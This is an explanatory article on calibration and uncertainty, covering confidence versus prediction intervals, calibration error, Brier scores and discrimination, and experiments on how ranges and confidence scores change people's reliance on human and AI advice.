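If new cases come from the same mix as the old ones, conformal prediction guarantees at least the target coverage on average, even if the original ranges were bad. But if the original forecasts are poor enough, the corrected range could be too wide to be useful, such as 10 to 110 lunches.

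The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to each kind of case. If one day in 20 is a public holiday, a 90% range could miss demand on every holiday and still meet its target by containing demand on 95% of other days. The method needs at least 19 cases for a 95% range and at least 99 for a 99% range.

### A range for an average or for tomorrow

Suppose the café's demand averaged 60 lunches over the last 100 Tuesdays, with a standard deviation of 10. Two different 95% ranges follow from these figures, if demand follows a bell curve:

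range for the long-run Tuesday average: 60 ± 1.96 × 10/√100, or about 58 to 62

range for next Tuesday's demand: 60 ± 1.96 × 10 × √(1 + 1/100), or about 40 to 80

Statisticians call the range for the average a confidence interval, because the average is a parameter, a fixed but unknown quantity. The range for next Tuesday is a prediction interval, because it concerns a single outcome. More data can make the confidence interval as narrow as one likes, but the number of lunches needed next Tuesday stays about as uncertain as before. A manager who took 58 to 62 as a forecast for next Tuesday and made 62 lunches would have about a two in five chance of running out.

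Advice studies often use "confidence interval" for more than one kind of range. Epstein and colleagues use it for ranges around individual answers. Hobor and colleagues asked models for a "95% confidence interval" but call the results credible intervals, the term for ranges that express a degree of belief.

The margins of error on AI leaderboards are usually confidence intervals in the strict sense. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions, the leading model scores 54.8%, plus or minus 1.94 points. The margin shows how precisely the test measured the model's accuracy, but not which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

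### Comparing stated confidence with results

To measure calibration, researchers group a system's answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. A hospital could, for example, do this for 20 of a system's X-ray readings.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 20 points |
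| 70% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 10 points |

Expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

(10/20) × 20 + (5/20) × 10 + (5/20) × 10 = 15 points, or 0.15

The system's average confidence is 75% and it is right 65% of the time, so it is overconfident by 10 points overall. The calibration error is larger because the formula uses the size of each gap but not its direction, so underconfidence in the bottom row doesn't cancel overconfidence elsewhere.

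The result also depends on how the answers are grouped. If the hospital puts the 50% and 70% answers together, their average confidence is 60% and 60% of them are right, so the gap disappears. The calibration error falls to 10 points, although no answer has changed. Twenty answers are also far too few for a reliable result, since one more right answer in a group of five raises that group's accuracy by 20 points.

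For this reason, ffrench-Constant and colleagues prefer the Brier score, which needs no groups. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The hospital's system scores 0.25, the same as if it had reported 50% every time. Reporting 65% every time would have given it a score of about 0.23.

### Calibration does not show which answer to doubt

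A system that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time has no calibration error, but its scores don't help users decide which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point about any system that gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. Such a system lacks discrimination, the tendency to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones.

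A system that reports 70% confidence on every answer and is right on 70 of 100 is perfectly calibrated. So is a system that reports 90% on half its answers and 50% on the rest, and is right at exactly those rates. The second system also gets 70 of 100 answers right, but a user with time to check 50 answers can check the ones marked 50% and find 25 of the 30 mistakes. With the system that always reports 70%, checking 50 answers finds 15 mistakes on average.

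AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for the system that always reports 70% and about 0.74 for the other system. *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC alongside calibration error because a system can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Ibrahim and Zaki found that choosing a model by calibration error alone can lead to the wrong choice. They studied "decision models", which choose from a list of answers and return a probability for each instead of writing text. A small open model had a lower median calibration error than Jev, a commercial model (0.128 against 0.157), but its scores were almost useless for ranking its answers, while Jev's were useful on most tasks.

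Temperature scaling, a way of rescaling confidence scores, changes a two-way classifier's scores but leaves the cases in the same order, so the same answers rank as most in need of checking.

### How well current models' scores match outcomes

The written scores of the best language models are now fairly well calibrated on some tasks. Ibrahim and Zaki had 19 models label short texts and conversations, for example by emotion or political leaning, and state their confidence. Across 15 tasks, the median calibration error was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.233 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The study counted a model's label as wrong if it differed from the human label, but people disagree about some of these labels, so some of the counted errors were not clearly mistakes.

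ConfidenceBench asked 15 models 200 questions, including hard arithmetic, exact words from famous books and facts that only someone who was there could know. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence each time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, despite being one of the newer models, so newer models are not necessarily well calibrated.

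The same model can be well calibrated on one test and badly calibrated on another.

| Test of Gemini 3.1 Pro | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| ConfidenceBench | 8.6% |
| Text labelling, median task (Ibrahim and Zaki) | 23.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (Scale Labs) | 51% |

These figures aren't strictly comparable. Scale Labs squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. The exam also includes only questions that several leading models had failed, which probably favoured questions on which models were confidently wrong. Still, the figures differ too much for a user to treat a good result on one kind of question as evidence about another.

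Jev's results also varied widely by task. Its calibration error was only 0.063 on features of Indian English, where Ibrahim and Zaki had expected it to do badly, but 0.538 on judging empathy in conversations. Jev gave at least 90% confidence to 78% of the empathy items and got only 38% of them right.

Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam has improved. When Scale Labs launched the test, all the models had calibration errors above 80% and accuracy below 10%. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported much lower calibration errors for these two models than for their predecessors. The top three entries now have calibration errors of 39%, 20% and 51%.

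Some of this improvement would have happened without any change in stated confidence. A model that always reports 90% is overconfident by 85 points if it gets 5% of questions right, but by only 35 points if it gets 55% right. Better accuracy doesn't explain all of the improvement, though. The entries with errors of 20% and 51% both answer about 46% of questions correctly, so the first must match its confidence to its accuracy much better.

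### How well their ranges match outcomes

The numerical ranges that language models write have done much worse. Epstein and colleagues asked models to estimate, to the nearest power of ten, quantities such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the right answer about 65% of the time.

Asking GPT-4o-mini for more certainty hardly improved its ranges. Its 90%, 95% and 99% ranges contained the answer 63%, 59% and 64% of the time. Ranges that the researchers calculated from its word probabilities contained the answer 85%, 89% and 90% of the time. Epstein and colleagues suggest that each time a model answers, it uses only some of the possibilities and leaves out the extremes. This would explain why the model's stated ranges contain the answer about equally often at all three confidence levels, but it remains a hypothesis.

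Hobor and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model. Larger models did better on this measure, called coverage, with about 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and under 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning effort made the ranges wider relative to the estimates but did not clearly improve coverage. Newer models may do better, but users have no good reason to take a written "95%" literally unless it has been tested.

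Conformal prediction brought coverage close to the target in both studies. In the larger one, each correction used at most 30 cases. With 30 cases and a target of 95%, the largest error alone sets the width of every range, so one unusual question could make them all much wider.

### What the figures leave out

A calculated confidence figure reflects the conditions in which the data was collected. If the office across the road from the café closes permanently, demand may fall by 20 lunches a day, but the manager's range will still be the forecast plus or minus 10. It will widen only after the record includes enough bad days. Language models have a similar problem. According to the survey, their assessments of their own answers become less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of question.

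A figure can also depend on a wrong assumption. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues used classifiers that sorted pictures into 16 categories, including bears, dogs and elephants but not giraffes. If shown a giraffe, such a classifier would still divide 100% among its 16 categories, and it might well give "elephant" a high score. If the café manager stopped counting the customers she turned away, she would record sales as demand on days when she sold out. Some large errors would then look small, and her range would be too narrow.

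Repeated samples and ensembles also can't reveal an error that all the samples or models share. On percentage questions from an American health survey, the median estimate from Hobor and colleagues' models was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. If ten samples all give a figure near 18% when the true value is near 40%, the answer will look reliable, and a range based on their spread will be narrow and miss the true value. Conformal prediction can widen such a range by using true values, but nobody has collected these for most questions that people ask a chatbot.

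## How a confidence interval changes the persuasiveness of an estimate

The café manager's system can show her a forecast of 60 lunches, either alone or with a 95% range from 48 to 72. The best guess is the same in both cases, so if the forecast with the range persuades her more, the range explains the difference.

### Two opposite predictions

Adding a range to a forecast might make it less persuasive by showing how wrong it could be. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, review research suggesting that some advisers deliberately sound surer than they are because they think expressing doubt would reduce their influence. Politicians may have the same worry. Stedtnitz et al. describe a fear that admitting uncertainty will erode public trust in both the information and the policies based on it. Some research that Gaertig and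 Simmons cite supports this view, finding that people were more likely to choose advisers who gave more precise estimates. The confidence heuristic, the habit of taking an adviser's confidence as a sign of knowledge, would also lead people to prefer such advisers.

A range might instead make the forecast more persuasive. Nobody can know exactly how many people will want lunch tomorrow, so giving a single number may seem naive. The range also lets the manager check her own estimate. Her figure of 40 is below the bottom of the range, 48, which suggests she has underestimated demand.

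Research on public forecasts tends to support the second prediction. Gaertig and Simmons cite a 2016 study by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people trusted scientists' climate projections more when the projections included a 90% interval. An earlier paper by Joslyn and LeClerc reported that including uncertainty in weather forecasts improved people's decisions and reduced the effect of forecast errors. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found no evidence that a numerical range lowered people's trust in a scientific source. They did find that saying in words that an estimate was uncertain made people trust the figure less, though not the people who supplied it.

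But people can trust a source without acting on its figure, and this research looked at their opinions of the adviser or the quality of their decisions, not at whether they acted on the figure. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* also notes that researchers know little about what happens when an adviser admits to a deeper problem that a number doesn't capture, such as weak evidence behind the estimate.

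### Confident manner and certain content

An adviser can sound sure of herself while giving uncertain advice, as when a weather forecaster says firmly that there is a 70% chance of rain. In a set of studies from 2018, summarised in Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, Gaertig and Simmons separated the adviser's confidence from the uncertainty of the advice. In some of the studies, participants predicted the results of that day's sports games with advice based on betting-market data. The advice was always good, but the advisers differed in how confidently they gave it.

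Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range of outcomes or a percentage. They also rated advice that a team "will probably win" below a prediction that it would win, although they were no less likely to follow it. When they had to choose between two advisers, participants more often chose the one who gave uncertain advice, especially when the stated probability was higher.

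These results are consistent with the earlier finding that people almost never relied on answers opening with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". That phrase suggests that the speaker doesn't know much, whereas a range from 48 to 72 suggests only that lunches are hard to predict.

### Twelve studies of the same advice with and without a range

The 2023 paper reports 12 studies that measured whether people follow the advice. All 17,615 participants could earn money for accurate predictions. In each study, some saw only a best guess, and others saw the same best guess with a range around it.

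In Study 9, the largest, 3,842 people predicted the total points scored in each of 13 American football games. They then saw a statistical model's prediction for each game, such as 45 points. Those in the range group also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. For each game, participants chose whether to submit their own number or the model's, and earned 10 to 25 cents if the submitted number was within five points of the result.

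The other studies changed the task, the adviser or the measure. In Study 3, people made a single choice for all the games. In Studies 10 and 11, they could revise their estimates, so Gaertig and Simmons could calculate the weight of advice. In Study 11, run in July 2020, participants estimated how many people in the United States would have died of COVID-19 by 1 August. The advice came from one of 16 real forecasting models. One of these models predicted 146,000 deaths, with a 95% range from 140,000 to 158,000, and the eventual figure was 152,870.

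In Study 12, participants estimated how many of 100 survey respondents had given a particular answer, such as preferring politics to sports. In both this study and Study 6, the researchers presented the advice as coming from a person.

| Study | People | Task | Stated chance | Advice followed without range | Advice followed with range | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 381 | Basketball | 75% | 32.3% | 35.4% | no |
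| 2 | 377 | Basketball | 90% | 18.7% | 25.0% | yes |
| 3 | 376 | Basketball, one choice | 90% | 10.4% | 17.5% | yes |
| 4 | 1,076 | Baseball | 90% | 50.6% | 49.6% | no |
| 5 | 1,222 | Baseball | 90% | 39.6% | 40.5% | no |
| 6 | 1,233 | Baseball | 90% | 31.1% | 35.4% | yes |
| 7 | 1,205 | Baseball | 90% | 30.1% | 32.4% | no |
| 8 | 1,156 | American football | 75% | 35.3% | 39.1% | yes |
| 9 | 3,842 | American football | 75% | 30.4% | 33.1% | yes |
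| 10 | 1,166 | American football | 75% | weight 0.30 | weight 0.32 | no |
| 11 | 3,622 | COVID-19 deaths | 95% | weight 0.48 | weight 0.52 | yes |
| 12 | 1,959 | Survey answers | 75% | 34.8% | 40.6% | yes |
| 12 | | Survey answers | 95% | 34.8% | 40.8% | yes |

People followed the advice more when it included a range in 11 of the 12 studies, and the increase was statistically significant in seven. If ranges made no difference, an increase in at least 11 of 12 studies would occur by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. The researchers had registered their plans for all 12 studies in advance, so someone would have noticed if they had dropped inconvenient results.

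The effect is small, averaging about 3 percentage points in the sports studies. In Study 9, the range changed roughly one choice in 37. When the advice was good, the range reduced underreliance only slightly. The football model was more accurate on average than the participants, yet even with a range they chose its number only a third of the time.

### When the advice was bad

Study 7 tested whether a range increases the persuasiveness of good advice more than that of bad advice. Half the participants received a model's forecasts of the number of hits in baseball games. For the rest, the researchers randomly moved each forecast up or down by 5 to 8 hits. Everyone first saw how their adviser had done on 15 earlier games, and people chose the good advice about 8 percentage points more often than the bad. The range had about the same effect on good and bad advice.

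This is a weak test, because the range's overall effect in Study 7 was only 2.3 points and could easily be due to chance. Judging by the standard error, a difference of about 6 points in either direction between the range's effects on good and bad advice could have gone undetected.

The ranges around the bad forecasts were also misleading. The good and bad forecasts both had a 90% range of plus or minus 9 hits. But if the good model's errors followed a bell curve, the range around a forecast moved by 6.5 hits would contain the result only about two-thirds of the time.

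Study 6 is more worrying because adding a range led people to rely more on an adviser who was less accurate than they were. The adviser, supposedly a person, gave random numbers between 13 and 26 hits. With the range, the share of choices that went to the adviser rose from 31.1% to 35.4%.

Users might learn to distrust an inaccurate range if they see that it missed past results. In Studies 4 to 6, some participants saw 15 past predictions and results before making their own predictions. Those in the range group also saw the past ranges. Seeing this record made people follow the advice 5 points less in Study 5 and 4 points less in Study 6, much as people in Dietvorst's experiment lost confidence in an algorithm after watching it perform. In Study 4, it made them follow the advice 9 points more, perhaps because they learned from the record how many hits a game usually has.

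The record did not clearly change the effect of the range in any of the three studies. But 15 games give people little evidence. A sound 90% range would miss only one or two of them on average, so a user would need a longer record to tell a sound range from a moderately bad one.

### Credibility, or a check on one's own estimate

Gaertig and Simmons consider two main reasons why a range might persuade people, one of which is credibility. People know that a football score is hard to predict, so they may trust an adviser who acknowledges it. Similarly, Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think reflectively considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, but not when the situation was highly certain.

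The other reason is that a range shows people when their own estimate is far from the advice. A difference of 20 lunches may seem small until the manager sees that her figure lies outside the 95% range.

The researchers looked for evidence on both explanations, but these analyses were exploratory, so they are better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them.

The main evidence for the credibility explanation comes from Study 12. Before choosing, participants rated the accuracy of the adviser's prediction and of their own from 1 to 9. The adviser's average rating was 5.37 without a range, 5.67 with a 75% range and 5.77 with a 95% range. Controlling for these ratings reduced the effect of a range on people's choices from 5.9 points to 2.1, which fits the credibility explanation. But the ratings and the choice appeared on the same page, so people who had already decided to follow the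 advice might have rated it more highly for that reason.

To test the second explanation, Gaertig and Simmons separated people whose first estimates fell inside the adviser's range from those whose first estimates fell outside it. For people who were not shown a range, Gaertig and Simmons used the range shown to the other group. The table gives the results for five of the 11 studies they could analyse this way.

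| Study | Estimate inside: no range | Estimate inside: range | Estimate outside: no range | Estimate outside: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.6% | 37.2% | 69.8% | 81.2% |
| 6 (random advice) | 26.2% | 28.0% | 45.8% | 58.8% |
| 9 | 23.6% | 26.5% | 56.2% | 60.5% |
| 11 | weight 0.43 | weight 0.37 | weight 0.49 | weight 0.56 |
| 12 (75% range) | 25.4% | 23.4% | 37.1% | 44.8% |
| 12 (95% range) | 31.7% | 28.2% | 36.3% | 46.3% |

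Showing the range significantly increased how much people followed the advice in eight of the 11 studies when estimates fell outside the range, but in only two when they fell inside it.

In Study 11, the overall increase of 0.04 combines two opposite changes. The quarter of participants whose own figure fell within the range gave the advice less weight when they could see the range, while the others gave it more. Someone who had predicted 150,000 deaths and then saw a range of 140,000 to 158,000 could easily decide that her figure was good enough.

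That would be a mistake if the model was more accurate than she was, because the values in a range are not all equally likely. If errors follow a bell curve, the best guess is nearly seven times as likely as a value at the edge of a 95% range.

Credibility alone can't easily explain this pattern, because it should make the advice more persuasive to everyone who sees the range, including people whose estimates are inside it. But the second explanation is hard to reconcile with the ratings in Study 12. Between 69% and 81% of first estimates lay outside the range, depending on its width, yet people's average rating of their own accuracy barely changed (5.74 without a range, and 5.69 and 5.71 with one). Perhaps the range reassured people inside it enough to offset the doubts of those outside. Or people may have thought better of the adviser without thinking worse of themselves. Credibility and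 the second explanation are probably both partly right.

The comparison between people whose first estimates fell inside the range and those whose estimates fell outside it also needs caution. People whose estimates were far from the advice may have known less about the subject, which could affect how they respond to a range. Within each group, chance still decided who saw a range, because people in Studies 11 and 12 made their first estimates before any range was shown.

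Gaertig and Simmons point out that people whose own estimates fall outside the range would benefit most from good advice. But a range can also lead them to follow bad advice. In Study 6, where the advice was random numbers, adding a range increased the share of these people who followed it by 13 percentage points.

### How much weight a range deserves

The two ranges in Study 12 were about equally persuasive, although one was wider. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people may care less about how much uncertainty an adviser reports than about whether the adviser seems to have considered it. They may be right, but the result doesn't show that people ignored the amount of uncertainty.

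How far a person should move depends on how accurate both estimates are. Let s be the spread of an estimate's errors, measured by their standard deviation. If neither estimate tends to be too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

w = s²(self) / (s²(self) + s²(adviser))

When the two spreads are equal, the weight is 0.5, the benchmark used earlier for an adviser as good as oneself.

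In one question from Study 12, the adviser's best guess was that 56 of 100 people preferred politics to sports. Some participants saw a 75% range from 50 to 62, and others a 95% range from 46 to 66. On a bell curve, a 75% range extends 1.15 standard deviations from the middle and a 95% range extends 1.96, so the implied spreads are

75% range: 6 / 1.15 = 5.2

95% range: 10 / 1.96 = 5.1

The second range is wider because it has to contain the answer more often. Suppose a participant's own estimate is 48 and her errors have a spread of 10. The third row of the table shows an invented range for comparison.

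| Range around 56 | Implied spread | Weight deserved | Best final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–62 (75%) | 5.2 | 0.79 | 54.3 |
| 46–66 (95%) | 5.1 | 0.79 | 54.3 |
| 26–86 (95%) | 15.3 | 0.30 | 50.4 |

A participant who did this calculation perfectly would respond to the two real ranges in the same way, and so would someone who saw a range but ignored the numbers. To tell them apart, an experiment would have to keep the stated chance at 95% and change the width, as in the last two rows.

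The formula also shows that a range can persuade for a good reason. Without a range, the participant has to guess how accurate the adviser is. If she assumes that the adviser's errors have a spread of 10, like hers, she should settle on 52. If the adviser then gives a range that implies a spread of 5, she learns that the adviser is more accurate than she assumed, and she should move to about 54. If she had assumed a spread of only 3, the same range should have made her follow the advice slightly less.

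This reasoning works only if the range contains the answer as often as stated, and the ranges in Study 12 were too narrow. The researchers gave each participant a best guess that was right, 5 too high or low, or 11 too high or low. The 75% ranges extended 5 or 6 from the best guess, and the 95% ranges extended 7 to 10. Both therefore contained the answer when the guess was right or off by 5, and missed it when the guess was off by 11. If the five versions came up equally often, the "75%" and "95%" ranges each contained the answer 60% of the time. The adviser's errors were typically about 7.6, which would justify moving from 48 only to about 53.

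Participants couldn't know this because they saw no past results. Study 12 still had one of the largest effects of the 12 studies, so a range doesn't need to be accurate to be persuasive. This matters for chatbots, whose written "95%" ranges contained the true value less than half the time in Hobor and colleagues' tests. None of the 12 studies used a chatbot, though, and people might treat a chatbot's ranges differently.

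### Wider and narrower ranges from an AI system

Fewer studies have examined ranges around an AI system's estimates. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, calls uncertainty information for numerical predictions under-explored and mentions one recent exception. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) has since tested the effect of a range's width, a question Study 12 left open.

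In Holstein and colleagues' first experiment, 80 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses from a few facts, such as the number of bedrooms, and could revise each estimate after seeing simulated AI advice. The advice was a price range that extended between 3% and 90% above and below its midpoint. The researchers used the midpoint to calculate the weight of advice, although participants didn't see it.

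People whose first estimate fell outside the advice's range relied less on the advice as the range widened. In the researchers' statistical model, they gave the advice an average weight of about 0.83 when the range was plus or minus 10%, and between about 0.47 and 0.61 when it was plus or minus 80%. For people whose first estimate fell inside the range, the weight stayed near 0.3 at both widths.

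People were right to give less weight to wide ranges, because the researchers had placed the midpoints of those ranges further from the true price. It is harder to say whether people whose own estimates fell inside the range moved too little, because the screen showed no best guess for them to move to. In Gaertig and Simmons's Study 11, the best guess was visible and people inside the range still moved less than people who saw no range, so the missing best guess probably isn't the whole explanation.

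Holstein and colleagues also varied the stated reason for the uncertainty. Some participants learned that it came from natural variation in house prices (aleatoric uncertainty), and others that the AI system had seen too few similar houses (epistemic uncertainty). The second group, whose reason concerned the AI's own knowledge, reduced their reliance somewhat faster as the interval widened, but the difference was not statistically significant.

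A second experiment, also with 80 people, gave everyone a range. Half of them also saw a separate label, from "very low" to "very high", for each source of uncertainty. The labels made no clear difference to the average weight of advice, which was 0.48 without them and 0.45 with them. In the group with labels, the average weight was 0.88 when both sources were labelled "very low" and 0.18 when both were labelled "very high". The median when both were "very high" was 0, so at least half of those responses ignored the advice.

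An exploratory comparison suggested that people rejected advice more often when a label marked one source of uncertainty as high than when they saw only the overall range. Both experiments began with a tutorial on uncertainty and excluded anyone who failed questions about it. Ordinary users get no such training, so they may pay less attention to the width of an interval.

The results suggest that an honest range can lead a user to give advice too little weight. When an AI system is less certain, its range is wider and so more likely to include her own estimate, which she may take as confirmation. Suppose the café manager's system gives a 95% range of 35 to 85 lunches around its forecast of 60. Her own estimate of 40 now falls inside the range, and she may see no reason to change it. But the range implies a spread of about 12.8. If her own errors have a spread of 10, she should still give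 the advice a weight of 0.38 and plan for about 48 lunches.

Holstein and colleagues had no group that saw advice without a range, so their experiments can't show how wide a range has to be before it persuades people less than an estimate alone.

### Where the results may not apply

All participants in the studies by Gaertig and Simmons and by Holstein and colleagues came from online panels in the United States. People elsewhere may be more or less comfortable with uncertainty. The predictions were also about things that most people know are uncertain, such as sports results and house prices. Gaertig and Simmons think that patients may tolerate uncertainty less and may prefer an expert who adds a clear recommendation to a forecast.

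The advice in the 12 studies came from statistical models or supposed human advisers. People may judge a language model's range differently, for instance because they doubt that the model calculated it. Participants in all 12 studies also had to write down their own estimate before seeing the advice. Someone who reads the advice before forming a view has no estimate to compare with the range, so a range may persuade them less if that comparison is a large part of the effect.

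The studies also leave open what happens over repeated use. Some participants in the 12 studies saw an adviser's past results, but none learned how their own choices had turned out before making the next one. The café manager, by contrast, sees demand every day. A perfectly calibrated 75% range will miss about one day in four, and Gaertig and Simmons don't know whether users would see such a record as proof that the range is well calibrated or as a series of failures.

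## How confidence scores change which recommendations people accept

A doctor must choose between "fracture" and "no fracture", whereas the café manager can move part of the way towards a forecast of 60 lunches. A confidence score of 80% can change the doctor's answer only by leading her to accept a recommendation she would otherwise have rejected, or to reject one she would otherwise have accepted. Her decisions improve only if these changes correct more mistakes than they cause.

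### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

In 2004, the psychologists Price and Stone published evidence for the confidence heuristic, which is the tendency to treat an adviser's confidence as a sign of knowledge. The heuristic is reasonable for a listener with nothing else to go on, because people who know a subject well are often surer of their answers than people who don't. But people can easily sound sure when they're wrong, and a badly calibrated AI system can give high confidence scores to wrong answers without anyone intending it.

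People rely less on an adviser's confidence when they can see how accurate the adviser is. Tenney's group found that confidence alone mattered less once people had evidence of whether an informant was sure when right and unsure when wrong. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, found that people fall back on confidence when feedback about accuracy is unavailable or hard to get. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule is usually in this position, because checking the answer would take much longer than asking.

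People who get no feedback may still judge an adviser by whether it agrees with answers they are sure of, an idea that Pescetelli and Yeung explore in *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation*. This works reasonably well for people who are usually right when they feel sure, but it leads people to overrate an adviser that shares their misconceptions.

The heuristic also doesn't hold for everyone, since reflective people can take high confidence as a bad sign. Palmeira and Heath found that when an adviser made several predictions, people saw more expertise if his confidence varied. An adviser could therefore seem more expert by lowering his average confidence and varying it more. An AI system's confidence scores usually vary from case to case, which may make them more credible even if the variation has little to do with accuracy.

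### Comparing two levels of confidence

A doctor who disagrees with an AI system can compare its score with her own confidence. If the question is yes or no, exactly one of them is right. Let p be her chance of being right on this kind of case and q the system's. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that the system is the one that is right is

q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

If the system is more likely than a person to be right, it will be right in more than half of their disagreements, so she should accept its answer. For example, if she has a 70% chance of being right and the system has an 80% chance, the system is right in 63% of their disagreements.

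Suppose a doctor and an AI system read the same 200 X-rays. The system gives 100 of them a confidence score of 80% and is right on 80, and it gives the other 100 a score of 60% and is right on 60. The doctor is right on 70 in each group. If she accepts the system's answers in the first group and keeps her own in the second, she gets 150 right. If she accepts all of the system's answers or ignores them all, she gets 140 right. Perfect use of a perfectly calibrated score therefore gives her ten more right answers in 200 X-rays.

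She can apply this rule only if she knows both probabilities. She has only a confidence score and her own feeling of being fairly sure, and either could be wrong.

### More selective trust without better decisions

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) ran an early test of whether people use confidence scores selectively. They asked 72 people to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as age and occupation. After 20 practice cases, participants made their own prediction in each of 40 more, then chose between it and a statistical model's. They gained five cents for each right final answer and lost two for each wrong one.

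Half the participants saw a confidence score before choosing, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores matched the model's accuracy. They chose equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%, so participants saw many more low-confidence predictions than they would have in a random sample.

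Without seeing the model's confidence scores, people switched to its answer about equally often at every level of confidence. With the scores, they switched more often when the model's confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch slightly less often when it was below 60%. The pattern was the same when people had to decide whether to use the model's answer before seeing it. Adjusting trust to how reliable the advice is in each case is called trust calibration. Each combination of conditions had only nine participants, but the statistical evidence for this pattern was strong.

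The scores did not make people's final answers more accurate, though. People alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate on average in every confidence range. A low score correctly marked a prediction as doubtful, but these cases were also hard for people, so their own answers were no better than the model's. When the score was high, people and the model already agreed on most cases, which left few mistakes to correct.

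In the X-ray example, this would be a doctor who is right on 60 cases in the first group and 50 in the second. The system is right more often than she is in both groups, so she does best by accepting all its answers, whatever their scores. If she rejects the answers scored 60% because they look unreliable, she gets 130 cases right instead of 140.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tried to give some participants an advantage over the model by training it without marital status, the most useful detail, and telling them it lacked this information. This made no clear difference. But the reduced model was almost as accurate as the full one (83% against 84% on a random sample), so knowing marital status did little to help people correct it.

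People may also have trouble working out from confidence scores when to trust a prediction, and *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Rodriguez, 2023) cites several lines of evidence that they do. When an experiment finds no gain in accuracy, that result alone can't show whether people had this trouble or lacked useful knowledge of their own. The switching rates help distinguish the two here, because they show that people did respond to the scores.

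### When the label matches the answer

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger benefit. In its experiment, 184 people worked on 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They answered each puzzle, saw a recommendation from a simulated AI system and then gave a final answer. The system was right on half of the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had solved about 26% on their own.

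Each recommendation came with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. On eight puzzles, the stated confidence matched the recommendation's accuracy, so the recommendation was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On seven, it was either right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. On the remaining five, the stated confidence was moderate.

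| Measure | Matched labels | Mismatched labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in accuracy | 20 points | 2 points |
| Index of giving up a right answer after wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Index of staying wrong despite right advice | 0.54 | 6.29 |

An index of 1 would mean people made the mistake as often as they avoided it. With mismatched labels, people mostly stayed wrong even when the system gave them the right answer.

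Fregosi and colleagues call the matched labels well calibrated, but they judged calibration one answer at a time. A perfectly calibrated system is still wrong on one in five of the answers it scores at 80%, and this experiment would have counted each of those wrong answers as miscalibrated if it had carried a high label. The matched labels also had perfect discrimination, meaning they separated every right answer from every wrong one, which no real system does on hard questions. In *When Does Advisor Confidence Improve Decisions?*, Chevrier and Massoni (2026) distinguish calibration from discrimination in human and algorithmic advisers, and argue that the usefulness of confidence depends on what it reveals.

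The gap between 20 points and 2 may also overstate the labels' effect. Fregosi and colleagues don't report how they divided the ten right recommendations among the matched, mismatched and medium groups. The split matters because people who are right only a quarter of the time can gain much more from right advice than they can lose from wrong advice.

Suppose the labels had no effect, and people corrected half their mistakes after right advice and gave up a fifth of their right answers after wrong advice. Right advice would raise accuracy by 37 points, and wrong advice would lower it by about 5. If five of the eight matched recommendations were right but only two of the seven mismatched ones, accuracy would rise by about 21 points with matched recommendations and 7 with mismatched ones.

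The two indices avoid this problem because they treat right and wrong advice separately, and they still differ greatly. Some of that difference could come from the puzzles, since each puzzle had the same label and appeared in the same position for every participant. A harder puzzle might leave people less able to recognise the right answer. But the puzzles are unlikely to explain most of a twelvefold difference.

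Participants rated the system's help as slightly more useful when its confidence labels matched its correctness (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed when the two didn't match. A simpler explanation is that people followed advice labeled high confidence and ignored advice labeled low, which helped them when the labels were right and hurt them when the labels were wrong. The confidence level itself affected ratings much more (2.48 for high and 1.87 for low).

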